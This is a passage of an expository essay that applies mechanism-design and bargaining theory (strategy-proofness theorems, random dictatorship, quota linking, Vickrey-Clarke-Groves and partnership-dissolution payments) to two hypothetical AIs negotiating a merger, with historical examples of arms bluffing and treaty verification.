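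The secrecy about submarines was also never complete. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986), a Center for Naval Analyses study, concluded that a reasonable analyst could have inferred from official American statements since 1970 that Soviet ballistic missile submarines were targets. Those statements revealed the intention but not how the United States would find the submarines.

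Holmes argues that states can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long give American stealth aircraft in the 1980s as an example. The United States let the Soviet Union learn that the technology worked, and apparently fed it false information about the details. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter stealth. Holmes adds that appearances can mislead even without a lie. American warships looked weak beside Soviet ones, which carried their missiles and guns on deck, but the American ships had better missiles inside their hulls.

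In other cases, whether a state offered proof depended on what it would lose by doing so. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. According to Green and Long, the interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces would have found it expensive to change their communications. They contrast this with a reported American programme to disrupt Soviet command systems, which the United States kept secret because the Soviet Union could have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly easily.

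### Paying to be believed

Rivals have also spent a great deal to convince each other that they were telling the truth. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles of intermediate and shorter range and let each other's inspectors watch. For thirteen years, each side's inspectors monitored the gates of a missile plant in the other's country. The 1991 START treaty required the two sides to exchange data on the numbers and locations of their long-range weapons and to broadcast most measurements from missile tests without encryption, so the other side could record them. A later treaty, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

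Inspections work much less well when the inspected side is trying to hide its arms. After the First World War the Allies sent officers to check that Germany was disarming, and Gordon reports that they made more than 800 inspections in six weeks in the autumn of 1924. A German liaison office obstructed them, and staff at many sites knew in advance that they were coming. The aircraft maker Anthony Fokker, who smuggled 120 fighters to the Netherlands, left a few behind so that the inspectors wouldn't suspect any were missing. The most important work went on at a secret training base in Russia, which the inspectors couldn't visit. In their final report in 1927 they wrote that Germany had never intended to disarm, but they gave no decisive proof, and Britain and France did nothing.

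A state may have to reveal other secrets to prove it is honest about its arms. *Dual Use Deception* examines this problem with a qualitative data set covering all modern armament technologies. If a weapon looks like a civilian product, inspectors have to search more intrusively to detect cheating. If the technology is closely integrated with a country's other systems, inspections could expose those systems to espionage. Missile silos require less intrusive searches because they have no civilian use and satellites can see them.

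These treaties are therefore weaker evidence about a merger than they seem. The United States and the Soviet Union had already spent years counting each other's silos from space, so they gave up less by confirming the numbers. They also verified things that inspectors could count. Neither side could learn its probability of winning a war from an agreed number of missiles, and that probability sets the weights in the merger.

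### The bluffs nobody found out

We know about these deceptions because something exposed them, whether photographs, an invasion, a defeat or a former employee. An exaggeration that no rival ever checked would look to historians like real strength, and a hidden capability that nobody used or disclosed might never be discovered. The most successful bluffs are therefore the most likely to be missing from the record, so we can't use the known cases to estimate how often bluffs succeed. The most famous cases are also well known partly because they ended in a crisis or a war.

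How rivals reacted while still deceived is better evidence, because it didn't depend on anyone discovering the truth. Britain built fighters and radar while it overestimated the German air force, and the United States expanded its missile programme while it overestimated Khrushchev's. Bluffs that were never exposed may have had the same effect. A state that pretends to be stronger than it is may frighten its rival into concessions, but it also gives the rival a reason to become stronger.

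## Why no merging rule without payments makes both sides truthful

Governments that bluffed about their weapons had no agreed procedure that rewarded honesty, but two AIs planning a merger can choose the rule that turns their reports into a successor. They could therefore look for a rule under which neither gains by lying. Several theorems show that when the sides must rely on reports alone, with no side payments and no proof, either no such rule exists or any such rule has a serious drawback. Whether a theorem applies to A and B depends on its assumptions.

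### Three or more possible outcomes

The best-known result is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) states it precisely. If each voter ranks the alternatives and a rule picks one without using chance, then at least one of three things is true: some voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking, one voter is a dictator who always gets their first choice among the possible outcomes, or there are at most two possible outcomes.

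The theorem concerns rules that meet two strong conditions. The rule must work for every ranking a voter could have, and honesty must be each voter's best choice whatever the others report. Economists call a rule that meets the second condition strategy-proof.

For two sides and three outcomes, the proof is short if we also assume that the rule never picks an outcome when both sides prefer another. Suppose the successor can make paperclips, thumbtacks or a mix. A ranks paperclips first, thumbtacks second and the mix last. B ranks thumbtacks first, paperclips second and the mix last. The rule can't pick the mix, so suppose it picks paperclips.

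Now suppose B ranks the mix second and paperclips last. The rule can't pick the mix, because both sides prefer thumbtacks to it. It can't pick thumbtacks either, because then B would have submitted this ranking in the first case. So it picks paperclips, B's last choice. B would submit any other report that got it something else, so no such report exists. With its ranking, A therefore gets paperclips whatever B reports. If A puts paperclips first but orders the other two differently, it must still get paperclips, since otherwise it would submit its original ranking.

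So A gets paperclips whenever it wants them most. B can't be guaranteed thumbtacks or the mix in the same way, because the rule couldn't satisfy both sides when A wanted paperclips most and B wanted something else. But the same argument, starting from A wanting thumbtacks and B wanting the mix, shows that either A is guaranteed thumbtacks or B is guaranteed the mix. Since B can't be, A is. Swapping thumbtacks and the mix in this argument shows that A is guaranteed the mix as well, so A is a dictator. If the rule had picked thumbtacks at the start, B would be the dictator.

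The proof uses an odd ranking in which A prefers all thumbtacks to a mix, which an AI that simply wants more paperclips would never do. If both sides know that the other ranks the mix second, a rule that always picks the mix gives neither a reason to lie, and it has no dictator. The theorem matters when A and B can't rule out odd rankings, which may well be the case for two AIs of different designs that can't read each other's code. Dai's all-or-nothing AIs come close to the odd ranking, since they value an even split no more than defeat.

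### Dividing goods when either side can refuse

The theorem also doesn't cover a successor that divides resources between two sides who each care only about their own share, because such sides can't have every possible ranking of the divisions. For this case, Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that when the sides own several goods and can refuse to trade, no rule can always produce an efficient division, leave each side at least as well off as if it had refused, and make honesty best whatever the other side reports.

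Roughly, this is because the rule usually has to pick one trade from a range of efficient trades that both sides would accept. A side that doesn't get its favourite trade in the range can misstate how it values the goods, so that the range seems to contain only trades close to its favourite.

Both conditions on the merger matter. If B couldn't refuse, giving everything to A would be efficient and nobody would have a reason to lie. If there were only one resource and neither side loved risk, a fixed 60-40 split would also be efficient, and neither side would gain by lying about its values. A merger between AIs that can go to war and that value different galaxies for different reasons meets both conditions. The merger can still be efficient despite Hurwicz's result, since Sobel found that two sides who both lie well can reach an efficient division.

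### Drawing lots for who decides

A successor can also use chance, and Gibbard's 1977 paper extends the theorem to rules that turn rankings into lotteries. Every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a random mixture of rules in which either only one voter's ballot has any effect or only two fixed outcomes are possible. An example of the first kind of mixture is to draw a ballot at random and adopt its first choice. An example of the second is to draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them.

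If there are at least three outcomes and the rule never picks one that everybody ranks below another, only the first kind of draw remains. The rule picks a dictator at random and selects the dictator's first choice. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.

Letting A and B report how strongly they prefer one outcome to another doesn't help, as Aanund Hylland showed in 1980. By his theorem, random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that satisfies a weak condition about unanimous agreement. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) gives a new proof of the theorem, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) replaced one faulty step of that proof in an erratum.

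For the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, random dictatorship is the draw from the first section, in which A decides with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Neither has any reason to lie about its values. If A wins the draw, its report decides everything, so it should report what it really wants, and if it loses, its report has no effect. Both sides prefer the draw to fighting because it gives them the same chances of winning as a war, without the damage. Both must bind themselves before the draw, because if B lost, it would rather fight for 0.32 than accept nothing.

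The draw can leave both sides much worse off than a compromise would. Suppose each side values the whole universe at 1 and half of it at 0.9. An even split would give each of them 0.9, while the draw gives them expected values of 0.6 and 0.4. The rule never picks the split because it is nobody's first choice. Gibbard's second corollary shows that if the rule must also never settle on a lottery when everybody would prefer another one, the only strategy-proof rule left is outright dictatorship. If A were the dictator, B would refuse to merge.

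One fix is to offer the even split first and hold the draw only if either side turns it down. Suppose each side's first choice is a universe devoted to its own goal, and both know this. A should then accept the split if it rates it above 0.6, and B if it rates it above 0.4, and neither gains by lying. This fixes the case where both rate the split at 0.9, but the rule still misses some good compromises. If A rates the split at 0.55 and B at 0.95, A turns it down, although the split is worth 1.5 in total and the draw only 1.

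The repair stops working once the sides' first choices are secret. Suppose B values the even split at 1, a universe of thumbtacks at 0.5 and one of paperclips at 0. If B admits this, the draw will lead to paperclips with probability 0.6 and the split with probability 0.4. A values the split at 0.9, so the draw is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 to it. A therefore turns down the split, and B expects 0.4. If B claims to want thumbtacks most, the draw looks worth only 0.6 to A, which accepts the split, and B gets 1. An AI that prefers a compromise can therefore gain by claiming to prefer a more extreme outcome.

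The draw also wastes whatever the winner doesn't need. With two sides, a simple remedy is to let the loser choose among the outcomes tied for the winner's favorite. The winner loses nothing by being honest about where it is indifferent. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that when voters may be indifferent between outcomes, no version of random dictatorship is in general both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness. The difficulty must come from larger mergers, because with only two sides, letting the loser choose second meets both requirements as far as rankings go.

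The draw also doesn't prevent lies that would change the 0.6 probability. If the probabilities come from what A and B say about their strength, a weak B gains by claiming to be strong, just as it did when the odds of victory set its share.

### A known compromise that each side likes in secret

All these theorems use the strict version of incentive compatibility. In *Efficient compromising*, Börgers and Postl (2009) ask whether the looser version, in which honesty only has to be best on average, is enough when the sides' rankings are already known.

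In their opening example, two partners are choosing a restaurant. One prefers Italian to English to Chinese, and the other has the opposite ranking. Each knows the other's ranking but not how much the other likes the English restaurant. For A and B, the three options could be a universe of paperclips, an even split and a universe of thumbtacks. Each side rates its favourite at 1, its least favourite at 0 and the split somewhere in between. Neither knows the other's rating of the split, but both know that the two ratings of the split are drawn independently from the same distribution, and they know that distribution.

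If the two sides count equally, the efficient rule is to choose the split whenever the ratings add up to more than 1. Otherwise the successor can pursue either favourite, because both give the same total. Börgers and Postl prove that no rule of this kind makes both sides honest.

Suppose the weights are unequal, with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A universe of paperclips then scores 0.6 and a universe of thumbtacks scores 0.4, so the efficient rule never picks thumbtacks. It picks the split when 0.6 times A's rating of the split plus 0.4 times B's rating exceeds 0.6. B can only gain from the split, so it claims to rate it at 1, however low its true rating. A always prefers paperclips, so it claims to rate the split at 0. The split then scores 0.4, and the successor makes only paperclips.

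With equal weights, the rule can reward a side for honesty with a chance of getting its favourite. Suppose that whenever the ratings add up to less than 1, A gets paperclips with probability 1 minus B's rating, and B gets thumbtacks with probability 1 minus A's rating. A then prefers the split exactly when its own rating is above 1 minus B's, which is when the ratings add up to more than 1. The same is true of B, so both are honest. But if each rates the split at 0.2, each must get its favourite with probability 0.8, and those probabilities add up to 1.6. Börgers and Postl show that any efficient rule that makes both sides honest would have to give each side the same average chance of its favourite as this one, so no such rule is possible.

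They then look for the second-best rule, which has the highest total utility of the rules that keep both sides honest. They compute it for 80 evenly spaced, equally likely ratings. With equal weights, it is almost the same as the efficient rule, but it doesn't choose the split when either side rates the split below about 0.08. This lowers total utility by about 0.015 per cent. Across 100 different distributions of ratings, the loss is always below 0.025 per cent. With unequal weights, the loss is larger, up to about 5 per cent.

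In their model neither side can refuse to take part, which seems a serious gap for a merger. Börgers and Postl also consider letting each side insist on a coin toss between the two favourites. The best rule then chooses the split only when the ratings add up to more than 1.25, and the loss rises to 2.23 per cent. But war is worse than a coin toss. If the two sides are equally strong and a war destroys a fifth of everything, each expects 0.4 from fighting. Börgers and Postl also analyse a simplified rule that is nearly as good as the second-best one. It gives every side at least about 0.42 on average, even a side that rates the split at 0. Neither side would choose to fight, so the right to do so adds no loss in this case.

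So the waste can be tiny, but the model leaves out much of what A and B might hide. It allows only one possible compromise, and each side already knows where the other ranks it. Börgers and Postl suspect that if the rankings were secret too, the second-best rule could only be found by computation.

### Reporting strong feelings only as often as expected

In Börgers and Postl's model, A gets a better chance of one outcome by accepting a smaller chance of another. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, get a stronger result by requiring a side that claims more on one decision to claim less on others.

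In a variant of their first example, A and B disagree about every issue. Each side cares about an issue either strongly, so that winning is worth 2 to it, or weakly, so that winning is worth 1. Both are equally likely, and only the side itself knows which is true. Ideally the side that cares more would win, with a coin toss to settle ties. If both were honest, each would expect 0.875 per issue. But with a single issue, each side always does better by claiming to care strongly. Both then make that claim, so a coin toss decides the issue and each expects 0.75.

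A rule can link two issues by requiring each side to claim strong feeling on exactly one of them. Suppose A cares strongly about issue 1 and weakly about issue 2, and thinks B is equally likely to make its strong claim on either. If A is honest and B claims issue 2, A wins issue 1 and gets 2. If B also claims issue 1, both issues are ties, worth 1.5 to A on average. A therefore expects 1.75 from honesty and 1.25 from reversing its claims.

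In the table, each side must claim strong feeling on exactly half of the issues. This sometimes forces a lie, because A may care strongly about both issues or about neither. On average, each side expects 0.8125 per issue, halfway between what it would get from coin tosses and from full honesty. As the number of linked issues grows, the share of forced lies falls.

| Linked issues | Expected payoff per issue for each side |
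| --- | --- |
| 1 (no link, both exaggerate) | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 0.828 |
| 100 | 0.865 |
| Full honesty | 0.875 |

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove the general result for a decision that repeats many times. The proof assumes that preferences on each occasion are independent draws from a known distribution, that each side's total utility is the sum over the decisions, and that the target rule is efficient on average. Each side must report each type as often as the distribution predicts, and the successor applies the target rule to the reports. As the number of decisions grows, payoffs in every equilibrium approach what they would be if everyone were honest. A side that is as honest as its quota allows gets close to its target payoff even if the other side lies, because the other side's reports must also meet a quota.

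The theorem also doesn't require payments between the sides or a common scale for their utilities. Jackson and Sonnenschein estimate that the share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined version for two bargainers, in which losses shrink exponentially.

A quota that forces a side to lie once can also lead it to lie again. Suppose a side must use each of three levels of feeling once over three issues, and its true levels are 3, 3 and 2. It could meet the quota with one lie by reporting 3, 1 and 2. But it does better with 3, 2 and 1, which contains two lies but gives the lowest level to the issue it cares about least. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that the original paper's upper bound on the number of lies was too low. With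 a higher bound, the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, and the theorem holds.

Letting each side refuse requires a small change to the rule. Jackson and Sonnenschein imagine a seller with 500 objects who values all of them highly. The quota would force her to claim that she values many of them little, and she would sell those at a loss. They therefore let each side see the results and then accept or reject the whole package. When there are many decisions, rejections become very rare. The change fails if a side can reject individual decisions, because it can then lie about some of them and reject those that go badly. A merger roughly meets the condition that a side can only refuse the whole package, since an AI that refuses to merge would go to war over everything.

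### Rivals that don't know what to expect of each other

A quota works only as well as the designer's estimate of how common each preference is. For people, the designer can often make that estimate by looking at others like them. But A may be the first AI of its kind that B has met, so B may have no similar AIs to base an estimate on.

In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) measure how much a wrong estimate matters. In one example, a doctor chooses one of three drugs for each patient and can prescribe each drug only to a fixed share of patients. With 200 patients and a correct quota, they prove that at most 10 per cent of patients on average get the wrong drug. With many patients and a quota that underestimates the need for one drug by a percentage point, fewer than 2 per cent do, so small errors do little harm. They also show that a quota still works when each side has unusual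 beliefs about the other, because whatever A believes about B, it knows that B's reports must meet the quota.

But someone still has to set the quotas, and A and B can lie to influence them. In the example with strong and weak feelings, suppose there are many issues and each side really cares strongly about half of them. If A convinces B that it cares strongly about 80 per cent, and gets a quota to match, its payoff rises from 0.875 to 1.025 per issue. B's falls to 0.65, which is worse than tossing a coin every time. The quota is in effect a merger weight, so A can still gain by lying about how often it cares strongly, even though it no longer gains by lying about single issues.

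The two sides could avoid this argument by giving each other equal quotas whatever they claim. If A cares strongly about 80 per cent of the issues but can claim this on only half of them, it gets 0.95 per issue, compared with 0.9 from coin tosses and 1.25 with a quota that fits it. B gets 0.875, compared with 0.75 from coin tosses. In this example, a strong claim raises a side's chance of winning an issue by 50 percentage points whatever the other side claims, so each side should use its strong claims where it cares most and doesn't need to know anything about the other. With finer scales, a side that can predict its rival's claims may gain by lying, as A did earlier when it moved its spare points to issue 2.

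Equal quotas help only if each side cares about some issues more than others. If A and B each care equally about every issue, each does exactly as well as it would by tossing coins. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a principal who leaves several decisions to a better-informed agent. Linking the decisions brings no gain if the principal knows nothing about how their circumstances are related.

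Independence is the assumption that a merger is most likely to violate. Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that each side's preferences are drawn separately for each decision, so a side that cares strongly about one is no more likely to care strongly about the next. But how much an AI wants each of a million galaxies depends on the same values. If B learns that A wants the first hundred badly, it has good reason to think A wants the rest badly too, and the number of independent decisions may be closer to one than to a million. The AIs also can't spread the decisions over time and watch each other's reports, as two trading partners could, because after the merger neither exists to make reports.

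Linking can't help with strength, because A has only one probability of winning the war. There is no series of claims in which it would have to admit weakness as often as it claims strength.

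## Making truth pay with side payments

Under a quota, A must give up one strong claim to make another. With a side payment, A instead gives up resources, which are transferred separately from the decision about what the successor pursues. Side payments also give A and B a common scale, which their utilities lack. B can't check a claim that a galaxy is worth a million units of A's utility, but it can ask how much energy A would give up for that galaxy and then hold A to the answer.

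### Paying for what a claim takes from the other side

Suppose A and B disagree about what the successor should do with one galaxy. Control of that decision is worth 8 units of some resource to A and 5 to B. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973, each side reports what control is worth to it and the higher report wins. The winner then pays an amount equal to what the other side loses by not having control. Here A wins and B loses 5 units of value, so A pays 5 and gains 3 overall.

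If A wins, it pays the amount B reported, so A's own report affects only whether it wins. A gets the same result from any report above 5 as from the truth, and it forgoes a gain of 3 if it reports less than 5. B could win only by reporting more than 8, and it would then pay 8 for something worth 5 to it. Honesty is best for each side whatever the other reports, so neither needs to know anything about the other. Without payments, this is true only under rules with serious drawbacks.

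The mechanism also works when there are many options. Each side receives a payment equal to the total value the others report for the chosen option, minus an amount its own report can't change. Its payoff rises and falls with the total value to everybody, so it wants the successor to pick the option with the highest total. The successor can find that option only if the reports are honest. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that all efficient rules take this form if they make honesty each side's best choice whatever the others report, as d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979) recount in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*.

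But A can't pay the 5 to B. If it did, B's report would determine B's own income, and B would claim 7.9 if it expected A to report 8. If B knew only that A's value was equally likely to be anything from 6 to 10, it would still exaggerate, claiming 6 instead of 5.

Refunds that the recipient can't influence, where A's refund depends only on B's report and B's only on A's, can't always return exactly what the winner pays. Suppose each side reports either 8 or 2. The winner pays 8 if both report 8, and 2 otherwise. The refunds when both report 8 plus the refunds when both report 2 must equal the total refunds in the two mixed cases, because both totals include the same four refunds. But the payments total 10 in the first pair of cases and 4 in the second, so no refunds can match the payments in all four cases.

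The payment of 5 therefore has to go to a third party or be destroyed. Two AIs that together control everything have no third party, and destroying the payment would leave them worse off on average than tossing a coin for the galaxy. If each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the higher value averages 6.67 and the lower, which sets the payment, averages 3.33. Giving the galaxy to the side that values it more and destroying the payment leaves 3.33 on average, while a coin toss is worth 5.

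### Payments that stay between the two sides

The money can stay with A and B if honesty only has to be the best strategy against an honest opponent. In D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's expected-externality mechanism, each side pays the other for the average harm its claim does, rather than the actual harm.

From here on, values are in units of 10, so A's value is 0.8, B's is 0.5, and each was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If A claims r, it takes the galaxy from every type of B with a value below r. These are a fraction r of the possible types, and their average value is r/2, so the average harm to B is r²/2. A therefore pays 0.32 for claiming 0.8, and B pays 0.125 for claiming 0.5, which leaves a net payment of 0.195 from A to B.

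Suppose A raises its claim slightly above r. Its chance of winning goes up by the same amount, which is worth 0.8 times that amount to A, and its payment goes up by r times that amount. The payment A receives from B depends only on B's claim. A therefore gains by raising its claim until r reaches 0.8, its true value. B no longer benefits from inflating its claim, because a higher claim raises its payment.

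D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that payments like these work for any number of sides and any set of options, provided that what a side believes about the others doesn't depend on its own type. They call this condition very restrictive and show that a weaker one is enough when each side has finitely many possible types. In either case the sides must agree on the probabilities, which is demanding for two AIs that have just met.

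The other weakness is that a side may refuse to take part. A side with value v wins the galaxy with probability v, and on average it pays v²/2 and receives 1/6, so its expected gain is v²/2 + 1/6. For A that is about 0.49. If nobody controlled the galaxy beforehand, A would take part whatever its value. But if A already controlled it, A would refuse, because keeping the galaxy would be worth 0.8.

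### When one side already owns the prize

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other set of payments can solve this problem. Suppose A controls a galaxy that B may value more. Their values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand whether a trade would help. Then no rule can always give the galaxy to the side that values it more, keep both sides honest, and leave both willing to take part whatever their values, unless an outsider contributes money.

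*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives a proof that starts from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. To keep both sides honest, B must pay A's reported value and A must receive B's reported value. If A's value is 0.5 and B's is 0.8, B pays 0.5 and A receives 0.8. Each side gains 0.3, but moving the galaxy creates only 0.3 in total, so somebody has to supply another 0.3. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gain from trade is 1/6, and the average shortfall is also 1/6.

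An entry fee can't cover the subsidy. An A with a value of 1 never sells and a B with a value of 0 never buys, so neither gains anything and neither would pay to take part. The rule also can't charge only the types that do gain. Any two efficient rules that keep a side honest give it expected payoffs that differ by the same constant for every value it might have, so a fee for one type must apply equally to all of them. The smallest subsidy that makes the rule work is therefore 1/6, which equals the expected gain from trade.

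Without a subsidy, some good trades must fail. If the rule lets an A with value s sell more often, it must also pay more to every A with a lower value, since they could claim to have value s. When values are spread evenly, buying from A therefore costs 2s instead of s. By the same reasoning, the rule can collect only 2b − 1 from a B with value b. For the payments to balance, 2b − 1 must be at least 2s on average over the trades that take place, so b must exceed s by an average of at least 1/2 in those trades.

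If every worthwhile trade goes ahead, the average gap between B's value and A's is only 1/3. Blocking all trades with a gap below g raises the average to 1/3 + 2g/3, which reaches the required 1/2 when g is 1/4. The best truthful rule therefore moves the galaxy only if B values it at least 1/4 more than A does. The average gain under this rule is 9/64, about 84 per cent of the 1/6 gained when every worthwhile trade goes ahead.

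A simple negotiation can do equally well. Each side names a price at the same time, and if B's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which A asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and B offers 2b/3 + 1/12, where s and b are their true values. Both sides lie, and they trade in exactly the cases that the best truthful rule allows. If A's value is 0.5 and B's is 0.7, A asks for 0.58, B offers 0.55, and A keeps the galaxy.

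In that case, both sides can work out from the offers that a trade would have helped them, but they still have to walk away. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that this happens 7 times in 32. If the two sides expected to reopen the talks, they would make different offers. The threat of war in our earlier example had the same weakness, because it deterred bluffing only if the two sides would really fight.

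When a trade fails, the galaxy stays with its current owner. McKelvey and Page (2000, *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*) show that under similar assumptions the most efficient rule always favours the status quo. Two AIs that expected to merge might therefore race to seize unclaimed territory beforehand.

The theorem doesn't apply to every sale. If everyone knows that B values the galaxy more, a fixed price between A's and B's ranges of possible values works. A fixed price can also work when each side has only a few possible values. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3 can trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing. Ausubel and colleagues add that efficient trade may be possible when the two sides' values are correlated. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, an uninformed third party who covers any imbalance in the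 payments can also make efficient trade possible, and the loss disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The theorem may also not apply to sides that can prove their values.

But the problem gets worse if A's private information affects what the galaxy is worth to B. Suppose only A has explored the galaxy, which is worth s to A and 1.5s to B, where s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Trade would always help. But if B offers a price p, A sells only when s is below p. The galaxy is then worth p/2 to A on average and 0.75p to B, so B loses money at any price. Ausubel and colleagues show that no rule produces any trade unless the galaxy is worth at least twice as much to B as to A. Hidden strength is this kind of information because it changes what a war is worth to both sides.

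### When each side owns a part

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, A can only sell and B can only buy, so A always wants to overstate its value and B always wants to understate its own. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who each own a share of something that should end up with one of them, such as a divorcing couple's house. A merger is more like this kind of partnership than a sale, because a 60 per cent chance of winning a war gives A something like a 60 per cent share of everything in dispute.

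Suppose A owns 60 per cent of the galaxy and has a value of 0.6. Against an honest B, A has a 60 per cent chance of buying B's 40 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of selling its own 60 per cent, so it expects to buy as much as it sells. Overstating its value would help when it sells and hurt when it buys. These effects cancel out, so a type in this position doesn't need a side payment to be honest.

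Under the expected-externality payments, a side with value v expects v²/2 + 1/6 from taking part. If it owns a share r, refusing is worth rv, so it gains v²/2 + 1/6 − rv by taking part. This gain is smallest when v equals r, where it is 1/6 − r²/2. That minimum is negative when r is above 0.577, so some types of the larger owner would refuse.

The smaller owner can fix this with a payment before the reports, as long as its own least willing type gains enough to afford it. The two sides' smallest gains must therefore add up to at least zero:

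(1/6 − r²/2) + (1/6 − (1 − r)²/2) ≥ 0, or r² + (1 − r)² ≤ 2/3.

This holds when r is between about 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, no other rule works either, because all truthful and efficient rules give the same expected payoffs apart from constants.

At 60-40, A's smallest gain is −0.013 and B's is 0.087. If B pays A 0.05 in advance, each side gains at least 0.037 whatever its value, and the galaxy always goes to the side that values it more. Cramton and colleagues show that the partners can do this by bidding. Each side pays its own bid and receives the other's, and the higher bidder gets the galaxy. Here a side with value v bids v²/2, so the payments are the same as before. The bidding treats both sides as equal owners, and the advance payment compensates the one that owns more. A more familiar auction, in which only the winner pays, works only if neither share is above 57.7 per cent,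 so it fails at 60-40.

An equal split works for any distribution of values, as long as it is the same for both sides. Mergers between equally strong sides are therefore the easiest to make honest. In a lopsided merger, the stronger side knows it is mostly a seller, and the problem comes close to Myerson and Satterthwaite's. How much inequality the rule can handle depends on the distribution. The advance payment does too, which Cramton and colleagues find disappointing because the rule's designer may not know the distribution.

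We calculated the range of 21 to 79 per cent by assuming that a side that refuses keeps its whole share. A war would destroy some of that share, which makes refusing less attractive. If a war would destroy a tenth of the galaxy, the same calculation shows that truth and efficiency are compatible when A's chance of winning is between about 10 and 90 per cent. If it would destroy a fifth, as in our earlier example, they are compatible whatever A's chance of winning.

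Equal shares also aren't always the best starting point. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) cites a 2011 result by Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston that efficiency is possible when each side starts with what it would receive on average under the efficient rule. If A usually cares more about galaxies than B and would win 70 per cent of them under that rule, a 70 per cent starting share suits A better than half.

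Figueroa and Skreta also find that whether truthful and efficient trade is possible depends on how ownership of several assets is divided. If A and B each control one galaxy, such trade can be possible when each side values the pair more than the two galaxies separately, because whoever completes the pair can pay well for the other galaxy. It is impossible when having one galaxy makes the other less valuable. If A controls both galaxies, the results are reversed. A border that gives each side half of the galaxies is therefore not equivalent to a split that gives each side half of every galaxy, even though both look even.

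These payments address only lies about values. If the shares depend on what A says about its strength, A still gains by exaggerating. Suppose the advance payment leaves the least willing type on each side with the same gain. B then pays A 0.05 at 60-40 and 0.10 at 70-30, so A gets another 0.05 by overstating its chances by ten points. Payments don't affect Fey and Ramsay's theorem about hidden strength either. The theorem already allows the sides to divide what is at stake in any proportion, and when utility is linear in resources, a transfer only changes the proportions.

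### What could serve as money between AIs

In these models, money is something that every side has enough of and values at a constant rate, whatever else it has. For two AIs, the obvious candidates are compute, energy and matter. Matter works well in Alexander's example. If A can turn every tonne of iron into the same number of paperclips, and B can do the same with thumbtacks, each AI values every tonne equally. Compute works less well because an AI values computers for what they help it do, and the thousandth data centre probably helps less than the first. Energy has more uses than either, but an AI with plenty of energy and little matter would gain little from more energy.

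The payment also has to outlast the two AIs, since neither can own anything once they have merged. A can therefore pay B only by having the successor set aside some energy for making thumbtacks. This makes the payment another clause in the successor's objective, and the same inspection that verifies the rest of the objective could verify it.

Ability to pay is a bigger problem. Cramton and colleagues assume that each partner has enough money to pay its highest possible value. In the galaxy example, the largest payment after the reports is half that much. A and B can make that payment if they are arguing over one galaxy and have a million others, but if they are arguing over everything, any resource they could pay with is already part of the dispute. When a side can't pay, the galaxy may go to the side that values it less. If control of the galaxy is worth 8 to A and 5 to B, but A has only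 3 units to spare, B can outbid A, and the galaxy produces 5 instead of 8.

The results also fail if utility isn't linear in the payment. Suppose A is so cautious that it judges every report by its worst possible result. Under the expected-externality payments, if A honestly claims 0.8, it could lose to a claim of 0.81 and end up with about 0.008. If A claims 1, it is certain to win and pays at most 0.5, so it ends up with at least 0.3. A therefore overstates its value. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism doesn't have this flaw for a single galaxy, because honesty is best whatever the other side reports, but it still wastes the payment.

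Satiable preferences cause a different failure. If 26 per cent of the universe would satisfy A completely and A has 40 per cent, it has 14 per cent to spare, so payments won't deter it from exaggerating until that surplus runs out. Payments don't work as compensation when preferences are all-or-nothing. If B needs 60 per cent of the universe to get anything it values, a payment that leaves it with less can't make up for losing, although a lottery could.

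A and B might also falsely claim either shape. An AI that would do badly under a payment rule could say that it doesn't value payments, and nobody could check this without inspecting its values.

### People who shade their bids anyway

Even when a rule makes honesty the best strategy, people often don't follow it. Parco and Murphy (2012) tested this in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, using a rule that gives each side the whole gain from trade. Buyers had secret values between 0 and 200, and sellers had secret values between 0 and 100. Both named a price at the same time, and they traded if the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's. The experimenters then paid a bonus large enough that the buyer earned their own value minus the seller's offer, and the seller earned the buyer's offer minus their own value.

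These are the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments for a sale, with the experimenters covering the shortfall. A participant's own offer affects only whether the trade happens. A seller with a value of 40 who asks for 60 earns nothing extra from buyers who offer more than 60, and misses every sale to buyers who offer between 40 and 60.

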